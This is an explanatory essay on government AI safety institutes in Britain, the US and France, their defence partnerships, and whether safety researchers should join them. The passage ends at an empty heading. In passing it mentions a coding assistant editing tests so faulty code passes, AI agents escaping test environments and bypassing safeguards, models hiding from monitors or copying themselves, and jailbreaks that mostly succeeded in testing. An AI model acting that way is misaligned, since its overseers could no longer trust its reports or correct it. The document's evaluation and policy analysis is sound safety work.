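# Civilian AI safety institutes as a route for safety researchers into national-security work

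## What the institutes are and why researchers might choose them

An AI safety institute is a government research body that tests advanced AI systems and tells officials what dangers it has found. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides Britain that now have something similar, including France and Japan.

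The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has had a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". Neither institute belongs to a defence ministry, though both work with defence and intelligence agencies. Some AI safety researchers want those agencies to have good advice on AI but do not want to work for a military, and they see a civilian institute as a middle path.

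On its website, the AI Security Institute lists three jobs: testing leading systems before their public release, informing policymakers in Britain and allied countries about emerging risks, and researching solutions, with more than £15 million in grant funding. The institutes are best known for the testing.

### One evaluation, from arrival to report

In a pre-deployment evaluation, outsiders test a model before its developer releases it. The British and American institutes ran their first joint evaluation of this kind in autumn 2024, testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic.

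The American institute signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic then gave both institutes access to the model before its release. In any such test, the evaluators have to decide which version they want. The public version has safeguards, meaning training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests. Because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, evaluators who want to know how much it could help a determined attacker sometimes ask for a version with the safeguards reduced or removed.

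The two institutes tested four areas: biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. Tests of knowledge are mostly sets of questions with known answers. In tests of skill, the model gets a problem, some software tools and a computer to work on, and a script checks whether it succeeded. In a typical cyber task, the model has to break into a practice machine with a planted flaw. A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so the staff ran other models on the same tasks for comparison. To test the safeguards, the American testers tried publicly known "jailbreaks", which are wordings that trick a model into answering what it should refuse, and most of them worked.

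The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October 2024, so the company could act on them before then. They published a joint report four weeks later, on 19 November, and called the findings preliminary. Neither institute could have blocked the release. A public report of this kind also doesn't show whether anyone briefed a defence or intelligence agency, which is the step that matters most for the middle path.

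The practice has since spread to more models and companies. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the United States, CAISI reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The testing often produces a list of faults for the developer to fix. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a parliamentary answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities".

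### How the two bodies began

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million (encyclopedia entry, *Artificial intelligence safety institute*). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government turned the taskforce into a standing institute that November, around the time of the international AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park.

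The Biden administration announced the American institute at the same summit. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that handles measurement and technical standards. The institute got a director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024 and an initial budget of $10 million in March. When the department announced the leadership team, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the work as writing safety guidelines, engaging with civil society and business, and cooperating with allies.

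The American institute was working with security agencies within its first year. In November 2024, while Biden was still president, it became chair of a testing taskforce that included the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The security role of the two institutes therefore did not begin with later governments.

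### Misuse, alignment and loss of control

The dangers that the institutes study fall under a few headings that people often run together.

Misuse is the simplest. A person uses a model to help them do deliberate harm, for instance to find a way into a hospital's network or to plan the production of a pathogen. The model may be doing exactly what its user wants.

Alignment is about whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A coding assistant that quietly edits the tests so that its faulty program passes is misaligned, even though nobody meant any harm. That case is minor because a programmer who notices can undo the edit, and the developer can retrain the model.

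Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It requires misalignment plus something else, such as a system's ability to hide from monitors or copy itself to machines that its owners do not run. Governments have been vaguer about the term. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked how the science ministry defined it and whether other departments shared the definition. In the reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Narayan referred to models "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" and said that many experts took seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control.

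Security agencies have a clear reason to care about AI misuse. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The MP who asked the question posted the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

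Alignment matters to the agency as a customer. An intelligence service that uses a model to sift intercepts, or an army that uses one to plan supply routes, needs the model to do the job it was given and to report honestly when it has not. If the model cut corners and hid this, the people relying on it might not find out until a decision had gone wrong.

In practice, loss of control already resembles an intrusion, though it may seem the least military of these subjects. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A defender who finds an intruder in a government network has to respond before knowing whether a person sent it. If nobody did, the state has no one to deter with its usual threats of arrest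 or retaliation.

AISI itself has raised this concern with the head of government. In a letter that Burnham read out to the committee, the institute said it believed, though it was highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also told the government that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

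### A researcher's choices

Suppose a researcher knows how to test models for these dangers and thinks armed forces and intelligence agencies should have that knowledge. That researcher has roughly four options.

Safety researchers can enter national-security work directly by joining a defence body or taking a contract from one. This puts them close to the decisions and gives them access to classified information about how the agency uses AI. It also means working for an organisation whose purpose includes fighting wars, and the employer or client will usually decide what the work is for. Many safety researchers are unwilling to take this route, some because they object to weapons work as such and others because they fear speeding up an arms race in military AI.

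A researcher can also refuse all such work. Refusing keeps their conscience clear and denies the agency the credibility their involvement might have given it, but it may not change what the agency does. If the agency was going to adopt the models anyway, it will get its advice from whoever is still willing to give it, probably the companies selling the models.

Independent evaluators, such as Apollo Research in London, are private organisations that test models for developers and publish some of what they find. Their staff answer to no government, but the organisations depend on developers for access and may have to compromise on what they publish. Byrne told Burnham at the same hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's account of how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An outside organisation without security clearances will also struggle to learn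 what a military is doing with a model, let alone comment on it.

Civilian institutes seem to combine several advantages for safety researchers. The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to top models, substantial computing resources, and colleagues who have held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government. It routinely shares its findings with officials, and its staff can do this work without being employed by the military.

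### The four conditions

The case for joining an institute rests on three claims. The first is that defence and intelligence agencies will use frontier models, and face attacks made with them, whether or not safety researchers help. The second is that these agencies will make better decisions if they have good evidence about how the models fail. The third is that a civilian institute can supply that evidence without drawing its staff into the work they want to avoid. The first two are fairly safe assumptions, but the case depends mostly on the third, which holds only if four things are true of the institute.

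1. *Separation.* The work stays apart from designing, choosing and aiming weapons. This fails if a test built to measure a danger becomes a tool that an armed force uses to select or improve a weapon.
2. *Reach.* Findings get to the people who decide how armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, early enough to affect the decision. This fails if reports stop with the developer or a civilian minister, or if the military reads them and carries on as before.
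3. *Independence.* Staff can report results that the government or a developer would rather not hear. This fails if whoever pays for the institute, or lends it the model, can delay, soften or bury a finding.
4. *Priority for loss of control.* The institute keeps serious people and money on the danger that brought many safety researchers into the field. This fails if its partners want answers about hackers and pathogens, and those requests fill the calendar.

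A researcher could want some of these and not others. Someone who only wants to avoid building weapons needs separation, and could accept military leaders never reading the reports. But the middle path is also meant to get advice to those leaders, which requires reach as well as separation.

The conditions conflict. An institute gains influence in a defence ministry by being useful to it, which tends to mean sharing staff, taking on classified projects and working on questions the ministry chooses. Each of these makes separation harder to maintain and harder for outsiders to check. An institute's civilian status also doesn't determine whether a particular experiment is defensive or offensive. Measuring how well a model breaks into a computer system is defensive when the result goes to the people who patch the system, but the same measurement would interest anyone looking for an offensive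 tool.

### Where the institutes sit in government

The common summary of where the institutes sit in government needs a correction for Britain and a large qualification for the United States. It places the British institute in the science ministry, the American one in the Commerce Department, and the French one under the defence and security secretariat.

AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which its website still names as its parent. In July 2026 the government moved that department's functions to other ministries, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. Jade Leung, who had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's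 AI adviser, became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). These changes probably extend AISI's reach, but they also leave less distance between the institute and politicians who might dislike its results.

CAISI is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but its reporting lines have shifted. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber directors. The commerce secretary had invited those directors to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, cited two former officials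 who said the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has also had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months in the post, and the head of its parent institute is filling in.

France, by contrast, tied its institute to the security state from the start. INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, dates from early 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for business, so applicants can see the security tie on the organisation chart. INESIA is a network of existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal existence. The secretariat coordinates policy and does not command troops, so working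 for INESIA is still quite different from working for the army.

CAISI, the American institute, gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's roughly $80 million. CAISI's budget is the same as its initial one in March 2024, although the number of companies with testing agreements has since grown from two to at least five. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. The Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment work on OpenAI's language models. Researchers may have more influence per person at CAISI, but when more urgent requests come in, it has fewer people to spare for work on loss of control.

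Neither the British nor the American institute has the legal power to make a company share a model. AISI relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and that goodwill wavered in September 2026 under pressure from the White House. Giving AISI the power to compel access would take an act of Parliament. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to consider its findings. The Commons committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, the absence of a power to stop a dangerous system, and weak protection for whistleblowers. The last of these directly affects any institute employee who finds something that neither the developer nor the government wants to hear.

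## The UK institute's 2025 renaming and its defence partners

Britain's institute got its present name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign ministers. At the AI summit in Paris, which had ended days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

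The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives the details. The institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing and domestic security. One early subject would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said its work "won't change".

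Ten days later Kyle (2025) told MPs in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". On the same day Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other parts of the department would deal with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that the institute now had instructions to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

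A new team and an abandoned subject are hard to reconcile with the claim that the institute's work did not change, and the trade press reported a changed remit. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a role broadened to include crime as well as the more existential risks. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) said the institute had taken on national security and dropped bias, copyright and freedom of speech, which annoyed the fact-checking organisation Full Fact.

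### Before and after

The best check on Kyle's claim is the plan the previous government published when it opened the institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from DSIT, the science ministry that then housed the institute, set out four areas for early testing. After the renaming, the institute published its own priorities in *Our Research Agenda*.

| Area in the 2023 plan | Where it went after the renaming |
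|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, obtaining weapons | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, human influence, and the new criminal misuse team |
| Societal impacts: manipulation, psychological harm, privacy, effects on democracy, bias, discrimination | Human influence and societal resilience, with no research area for bias or discrimination |
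| System safety and security: how well safeguards hold | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems |

Kyle's claim holds for three of the table's four rows. In the fourth, the institute kept its work on manipulation and added work on how society copes with AI, including overreliance and disruption to jobs, but dropped bias and discrimination. The table compares only headings, however, and the institute could keep a heading while assigning hardly anyone to the work.

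The institute was already doing security work before it was renamed. In August 2024, six months before the Munich announcement, DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids for a £950,000 contract to help the institute test language models on chemistry and biology. The supplier would help with studies of "human uplift", which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. It would also help test whether models comply with dangerous requests and calibrate the software that grades their answers.

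The meaning of "security" changed with the new name. In 2023 DSIT used "AI security" for protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and "AI safety" for all harms from AI, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, nearly everything on Kyle's Munich list was safety work. In the new name, "security" means protecting the country and its people, as it would at an intelligence agency. Applicants who remember the older usage may misjudge what a post involves.

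The institute's publications since then have been more varied than the Munich list. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Around the same time it published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and agreed with Microsoft to study societal resilience alongside dangerous capabilities.

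In July 2025, five months after the AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team was announced, UKTN found the institute still advertising for someone to lead it. To test models for criminal misuse, institute staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without alerting the auditors. They put many reworded versions to a range of models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these early tests used only text and single questions, and measured whether a model would help, not whether the help was any good.

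Later plans partly fix this. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes tests with generated audio, images and video, exercises in which experts play the criminal, and searches of anonymised usage data for signs of misuse. National-security and serious-crime specialists in government advise on all of this work. A researcher who objects to weapons work but not to policing would have few objections to it.

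### Three kinds of security work

Whether the defence partnerships are equally easy to accept depends on what the partners want, because "working with defence" can mean at least three different activities.

*Threat assessment* means finding out what an enemy or a criminal could do with AI. For example, assessors might test whether a model can help someone with ordinary laboratory training make a dangerous virus. The results go to people who can prevent this, such as the model's developer.

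*Assurance* means checking that the state's own AI does what it should. An army might test whether its planning software still gives sensible answers when data are missing or an enemy has planted false data.

*Capability building* means making something that armed forces or spies use against an adversary, such as a targeting system or a tool for breaking into networks.

Britain funds both the assurance of military AI and the far larger effort to build military capability. Assurance has its own specialists and a small market of suppliers, but techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reported that both supply and demand were still limited. In the parliamentary answer *Armed Forces* (July 2026), the Ministry of Defence put spending on autonomous systems at more than £5 billion over four years. It also committed £1.8 billion to a "Digital Targeting Web" and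 named three AI projects meant to speed up decisions, improve targeting and link sensors to weapons, but it didn't mention AISI.

Ministers describe AISI's work as separate from the government's national-security agenda for AI. In a March 2026 reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the AI minister, said that this agenda would support new defence capabilities and that AISI's research on risks would complement it.

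Most people who favour the middle path would do threat assessment but refuse to build capabilities. They are likely to disagree about assurance work, because a more reliable targeting system might kill fewer bystanders but is also a better weapon.

### The defence laboratory

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, does a good deal of work building military capabilities. Its *AI and data science* describes using AI to direct surveillance. It also describes a common standard, tried out in NATO exercises, that lets the AI in different military sensors work together. AISI needs Dstl's long experience of defending troops and civilians against chemical and biological weapons.

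Testers need to know whether a model's fluent answer about making a pathogen more infectious would work, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In a 2023 paper, DSIT argued that only governments could run tests on national-security questions because only they had access to the most sensitive knowledge. The paper already promised to draw on defence and intelligence expertise. In a job advert with a September 2026 deadline, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, the AI Security Institute sought a virologist who could tell scientifically meaningful answers from merely plausible ones.

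Official descriptions of the partnership vary. According to the press release, AISI would work with Dstl to assess "the risks posed by frontier AI". In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that scientists already "collaborate closely" with the laboratory to assess "the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI", meaning those useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The letter's wording is looser, because an assessment of what a model can do in chemistry would help a ministry whether it wanted to guard against the model or use it.

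The AI Security Institute's research agenda supports the defensive reading, because it defines dual-use science work as the study of risks, including misuse, from AI that is very good at science. But the institute says in a footnote that the agenda will not cover the details of this work, so outsiders know least about the branch with the closest documented tie to the Ministry of Defence.

Job adverts give a little more detail, and the most specific is the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, from July 2026. The postholder would manage technical relations with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence, the UK Health Security Agency and others, which includes arranging to share data, carrying out joint technical work, and working out what access the team needs to classified computers. Other colleagues present the results and work to get the research used. So the relationship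 goes beyond occasional meetings, and at least some of the shared work is classified.

The AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, and some posts need no national-security vetting. The virologist on its Chem-Bio team, however, would need Developed Vetting, the highest of the usual British clearances, which normally requires about ten years' residence in Britain. The institute also reserves a programming job on the same team, *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*, for British nationals. A foreign safety researcher can probably join the institute, but at least one post on this team is closed to them, and others may require years of residence in Britain first.

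Kyle's letter, the agenda and the adverts show that the partnership exists, covers chemistry and biology, and involves shared data and joint work. None of them mentions a specific study with Dstl, a contract between the two bodies, or a scientist on loan from one to the other. The adverts are also weaker evidence than finished work would be, because they describe what a new employee would do.

On the available evidence, this is threat assessment. The chemistry and biology team's stated purpose is to measure what models can do, how people might misuse them, and whether safeguards would stop it. DSIT made the clearest written promise of separation in the 2024 tender, where it stated that all of the institute's biological evaluation research would rest on "peaceful applications of biology". That is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher might want the promise in a more binding document than a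 procurement notice.

AISI's findings have an obvious route into the Ministry of Defence, at least on this subject. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had set a level of dangerous capability that would trigger action. Narayan's answer, also on Parallel Parliament, was that four departments manage the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and define the thresholds for harm. The Ministry of Defence is one of the four, and AISI's research supports the departments' decisions.

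### The National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on defending their networks and helps them when attackers get in. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which also spies on foreign communications. AISI's partnership with the NCSC therefore connects it to an agency that could also use effective attack methods for spying.

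The AI Security Institute works with the NCSC and other security partners to identify scenarios in which an AI-assisted attack would do serious damage, such as an attack on critical national infrastructure. Its staff then work out which skills a model would need for that attack and build tests for them. When the institute published its agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber tests, covering reconnaissance, the search for software flaws and malware development. The hardest required roughly the skill of a human expert. Specialists also probe the models by hand, because automated tests often underestimate what a model can do.

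That search for the upper limit brings the work close to making tools. Models tend to do better with good software around them, so the staff build agents, and sometimes train models further, to avoid underestimating what an attacker could achieve. At the time of the agenda, their agent had the highest known score on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. The result is a system that is better at breaking into computers than the one the developer gave them. A researcher who cares about separation could reasonably ask at interview who else in government can get a copy.

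This work is again threat assessment with some practical help for defenders, who receive most of the results. The institute looks for ways to harden networks and give defenders access to powerful models on better terms than attackers, and it advises developers on which requests their models should refuse. Its August 2026 recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists the NCSC, the American government and AI companies as the team's collaborators. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the NCSC and "defence science agencies" work closely with the institute to monitor developments and address cyber threats.

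The flow of information back to AISI is weaker. In March 2026 an MP asked how the institute receives systematic reports of incidents involving autonomous AI in critical infrastructure. In a reply on Parallel Parliament, Narayan described exchanging information with AI developers and sharing AISI's insights with departments, but mentioned no channel for incident reports. If there isn't one, the institute's staff may not hear promptly about incidents involving the dangers they test for.

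### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is harder to classify, partly because it is a network of organisations and those organisations list its members differently. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* reported that the government launched it at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024 with £8.2 million of initial funding, and that the AI Safety Institute, one of the contributors, seemed to cover much of the same ground.

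Plexal, which runs LASR's work with industry, named both the institute and Dstl among the partners at the launch. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists GCHQ and the NCSC but neither the institute nor Dstl. On LASR's own site, *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists only "HM Government" for the public side. Kyle named LASR as a partner in February 2025, and AISI's agenda mentions it as a collaborator on cyber scenarios, which is a small role in a fairly large programme.

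LASR's aims are also broader than AISI's. It aims to strengthen national security and defence while supporting commercial advantage, and the government's role is to help companies turn research into "dual-use tools, techniques and capabilities". Much of this work, but not all, is assurance, because organisations that use AI need to know that nobody can corrupt their systems.

In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised for engineers to join LASR's new Offensive Security Unit. The unit will "identify, design and assess new AI-enabled offensive techniques", working closely with government partners. Its stated purpose is defensive, on the grounds that nobody can prepare for future attacks without understanding them. But designing a new technique goes further than measuring what an existing model can do, and attackers could use a working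 prototype as easily as defenders could.

A director at the Turing Institute runs this unit as part of the institute's defence programme. The advert doesn't mention AISI, but the day-to-day work sounds similar enough that anyone comparing the jobs would need to look closely. Engineers in both places build practice networks, run AI agents against them and brief officials on the results. The Turing post offered £45,505 to £51,465, while most AISI technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. A more important difference is that the Turing job description includes inventing attacks.

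### Ties beyond the named partners

AISI also works with national-security partners that it does not name. In its review of 2025, it reported running exercises and briefings with them to help them plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. After the head of MI5 spoke publicly about autonomous AI in October 2025, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the department was assessing such threats with the intelligence agencies, AISI and the Turing Institute, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister included the risk of misalignment, so the security partners' interests extend beyond crime, cyberattacks and pathogens.

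Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in early 2026, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. When the government looked for a permanent director that June, it made relations with the security agencies central to the job. According to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the director would lead the institute's engagement with them and support decisions in "time-critical and high-risk contexts". The institute then had about 200 staff, some of them in national-security roles. The director would share the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who runs the science. This gives researchers their own senior representative, though the person who leads engagement with the agencies doesn't decide what to study.

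### AI Now's objection

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the social effects of AI. On the day of the announcement, Khlaaf (2025) took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier models in defence and national security. Khlaaf argued that such models are open to cyber-attack, and that an adversary could extract the sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf warned that the institute might approve them before they were ready if it gave them only superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security", and said that proper evaluation had to be independent and "insulated from industry partnerships".

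Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had given a different account in the press release, saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security." The 2023 plan supports much of that, since it put dual-use capabilities first among its priorities and included cooperation with defence. But the government had also asked the institute to study discrimination and other social harms, which Hogarth did not mention. His account also doesn't really answer Khlaaf, because an institute could have worked on security since 2023 and still be moving from studying attackers to approving military systems.

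The documents contain little evidence of that move. Khlaaf feared bad assurance, in which a civilian institute vouches for a model that armed forces then rely on. AISI's documented work with Dstl and the NCSC is about what attackers could do. Under the 2023 plan, the institute would not declare any system "safe". The nearest thing to assurance in the research agenda is work on stopping outsiders from poisoning a model's training data or giving the model hidden instructions, which would benefit civilian users such as banks as well as armies.

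Khlaaf's view of the government's overall direction is better supported, because the government has since committed billions to military AI, mostly through the Ministry of Defence. The point about industry also holds. The UK government announced the Dstl partnership in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A different government unit made that agreement, but AISI still needs Anthropic's goodwill to test the company's models. The work with Dstl is largely secret, so outsiders can't check whether the scrutiny there is any better than Khlaaf expected.

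The same evidence suggests that the middle path keeps researchers separate from military work but may also limit their influence on it. A researcher could join AISI hoping to warn the armed forces about flaws in the models they are adopting, and then spend the whole time studying what criminals and hostile states might do with other models.

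## US testing in classified settings and the taskforce with the Pentagon

CAISI has closer documented ties to a military than the British institute does. It leads a standing taskforce that includes the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Since May 2026, its agreements with AI companies have also allowed testing in classified settings. These ties should help findings reach defence officials, but they also make it harder for a researcher to know how those officials will use the findings.

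### The new mandate of June 2025

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised to free innovators from such standards. He then said that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint about regulations was also odd because the institute had never had regulatory power.

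The department gave CAISI six kinds of work:

- write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security with the rest of NIST
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security
- compare American and adversary systems, and track the adoption of foreign ones
- search adversaries' systems for backdoors, foreign influence and other covert behaviour
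- develop and run tests with the Pentagon, the Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

Most of the testing continued after the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie's comment for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the same core mission under a new name. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, while evaluations of safety and vulnerabilities continued.

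The institute mostly lost work other than the testing itself. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, had spoken of safety guidelines, civil society and cooperation with allies. Lutnick listed security guidelines instead, did not mention civil society, and described an international role that consists largely of protecting American companies from other countries' rules.

Loss of control is not on the list either. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other subjects, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to argue for work on a danger that lies mostly in the future. The closest item is the search for covert, malicious behaviour, which applies to adversaries' systems. CAISI's mandate would clearly cover a Chinese model that secretly worked against its users, but studying the same behaviour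 in an American model would be harder to justify.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The cooperation with defence agencies on Lutnick's list was already under way. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce dates from 20 November 2024, when the institute still had "safety" in its name. The Commerce Department chairs it through CAISI. NIST listed these other founding members:

| Department | Named participants |
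|---|---|
| Defense | The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA |
| Energy | Ten national laboratories |
| Homeland Security | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Health and Human Services | The National Institutes of Health |

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, which did not name the newcomers. Members contribute experts, equipment and computing. They are supposed to jointly design new tests and assess risks, and to hold red-teaming exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

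The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last is the most awkward for a researcher who wants to stay away from weapons. Testing whether a model would help a hostile army plan an ambush is threat assessment, but the Pentagon could use the same score to judge whether the model would help its own planners. A test of military planning could serve either of the purposes NIST gave the taskforce, which are to stop adversaries from misusing American inventions and to maintain American leadership in AI.

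Very little is public about what the taskforce has tested. NIST did not name a model that TRAINS had examined, a test it had completed or a decision that had followed in either the founding announcement or the May 2026 update. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026), which has the best description of the taskforce's routine work, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. TRAINS therefore seems to work partly as a pool of specialists who help with CAISI's tests and comment on them.

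The taskforce is still the most direct documented link between either civilian institute and a military. The Pentagon's digital and AI office was set up to spread AI through the armed forces, so the people who hear about a model's faults may work close to the people who want to adopt it. AISI's known contacts with the Ministry of Defence run mainly through scientists and chemical-weapons policy. A seat on a taskforce doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on what they learn there, and the Pentagon makes its own decisions about which AI systems to use.

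### What the companies agreed to

The agreements of May 2026 cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They allow CAISI to test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Its published reports on Chinese models account for only a few of these.

CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* described this as bringing them into line with the administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, which are usually statements of intent with little legal force.

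According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI explained the practice more precisely two months later in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares that Chinese model with American ones.

CAISI tested the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their separate filters switched off, so that blocked requests would not hide the models' upper limit. It left their trained refusals in place. When it tested safeguards, CAISI tested American models with the filters on, in the same configuration the public uses.

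The government's testers can therefore work with a version that is more useful to an attacker than the one on sale. NIST has not said publicly what other agencies may do with what they learn from it. The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If its staff help measure how well models attack computers, they also learn which model would be best for their own operations. The agreements may limit how agencies use this knowledge, but a job applicant can't rely on terms that NIST hasn't described.

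### Classified tests and who sees the results

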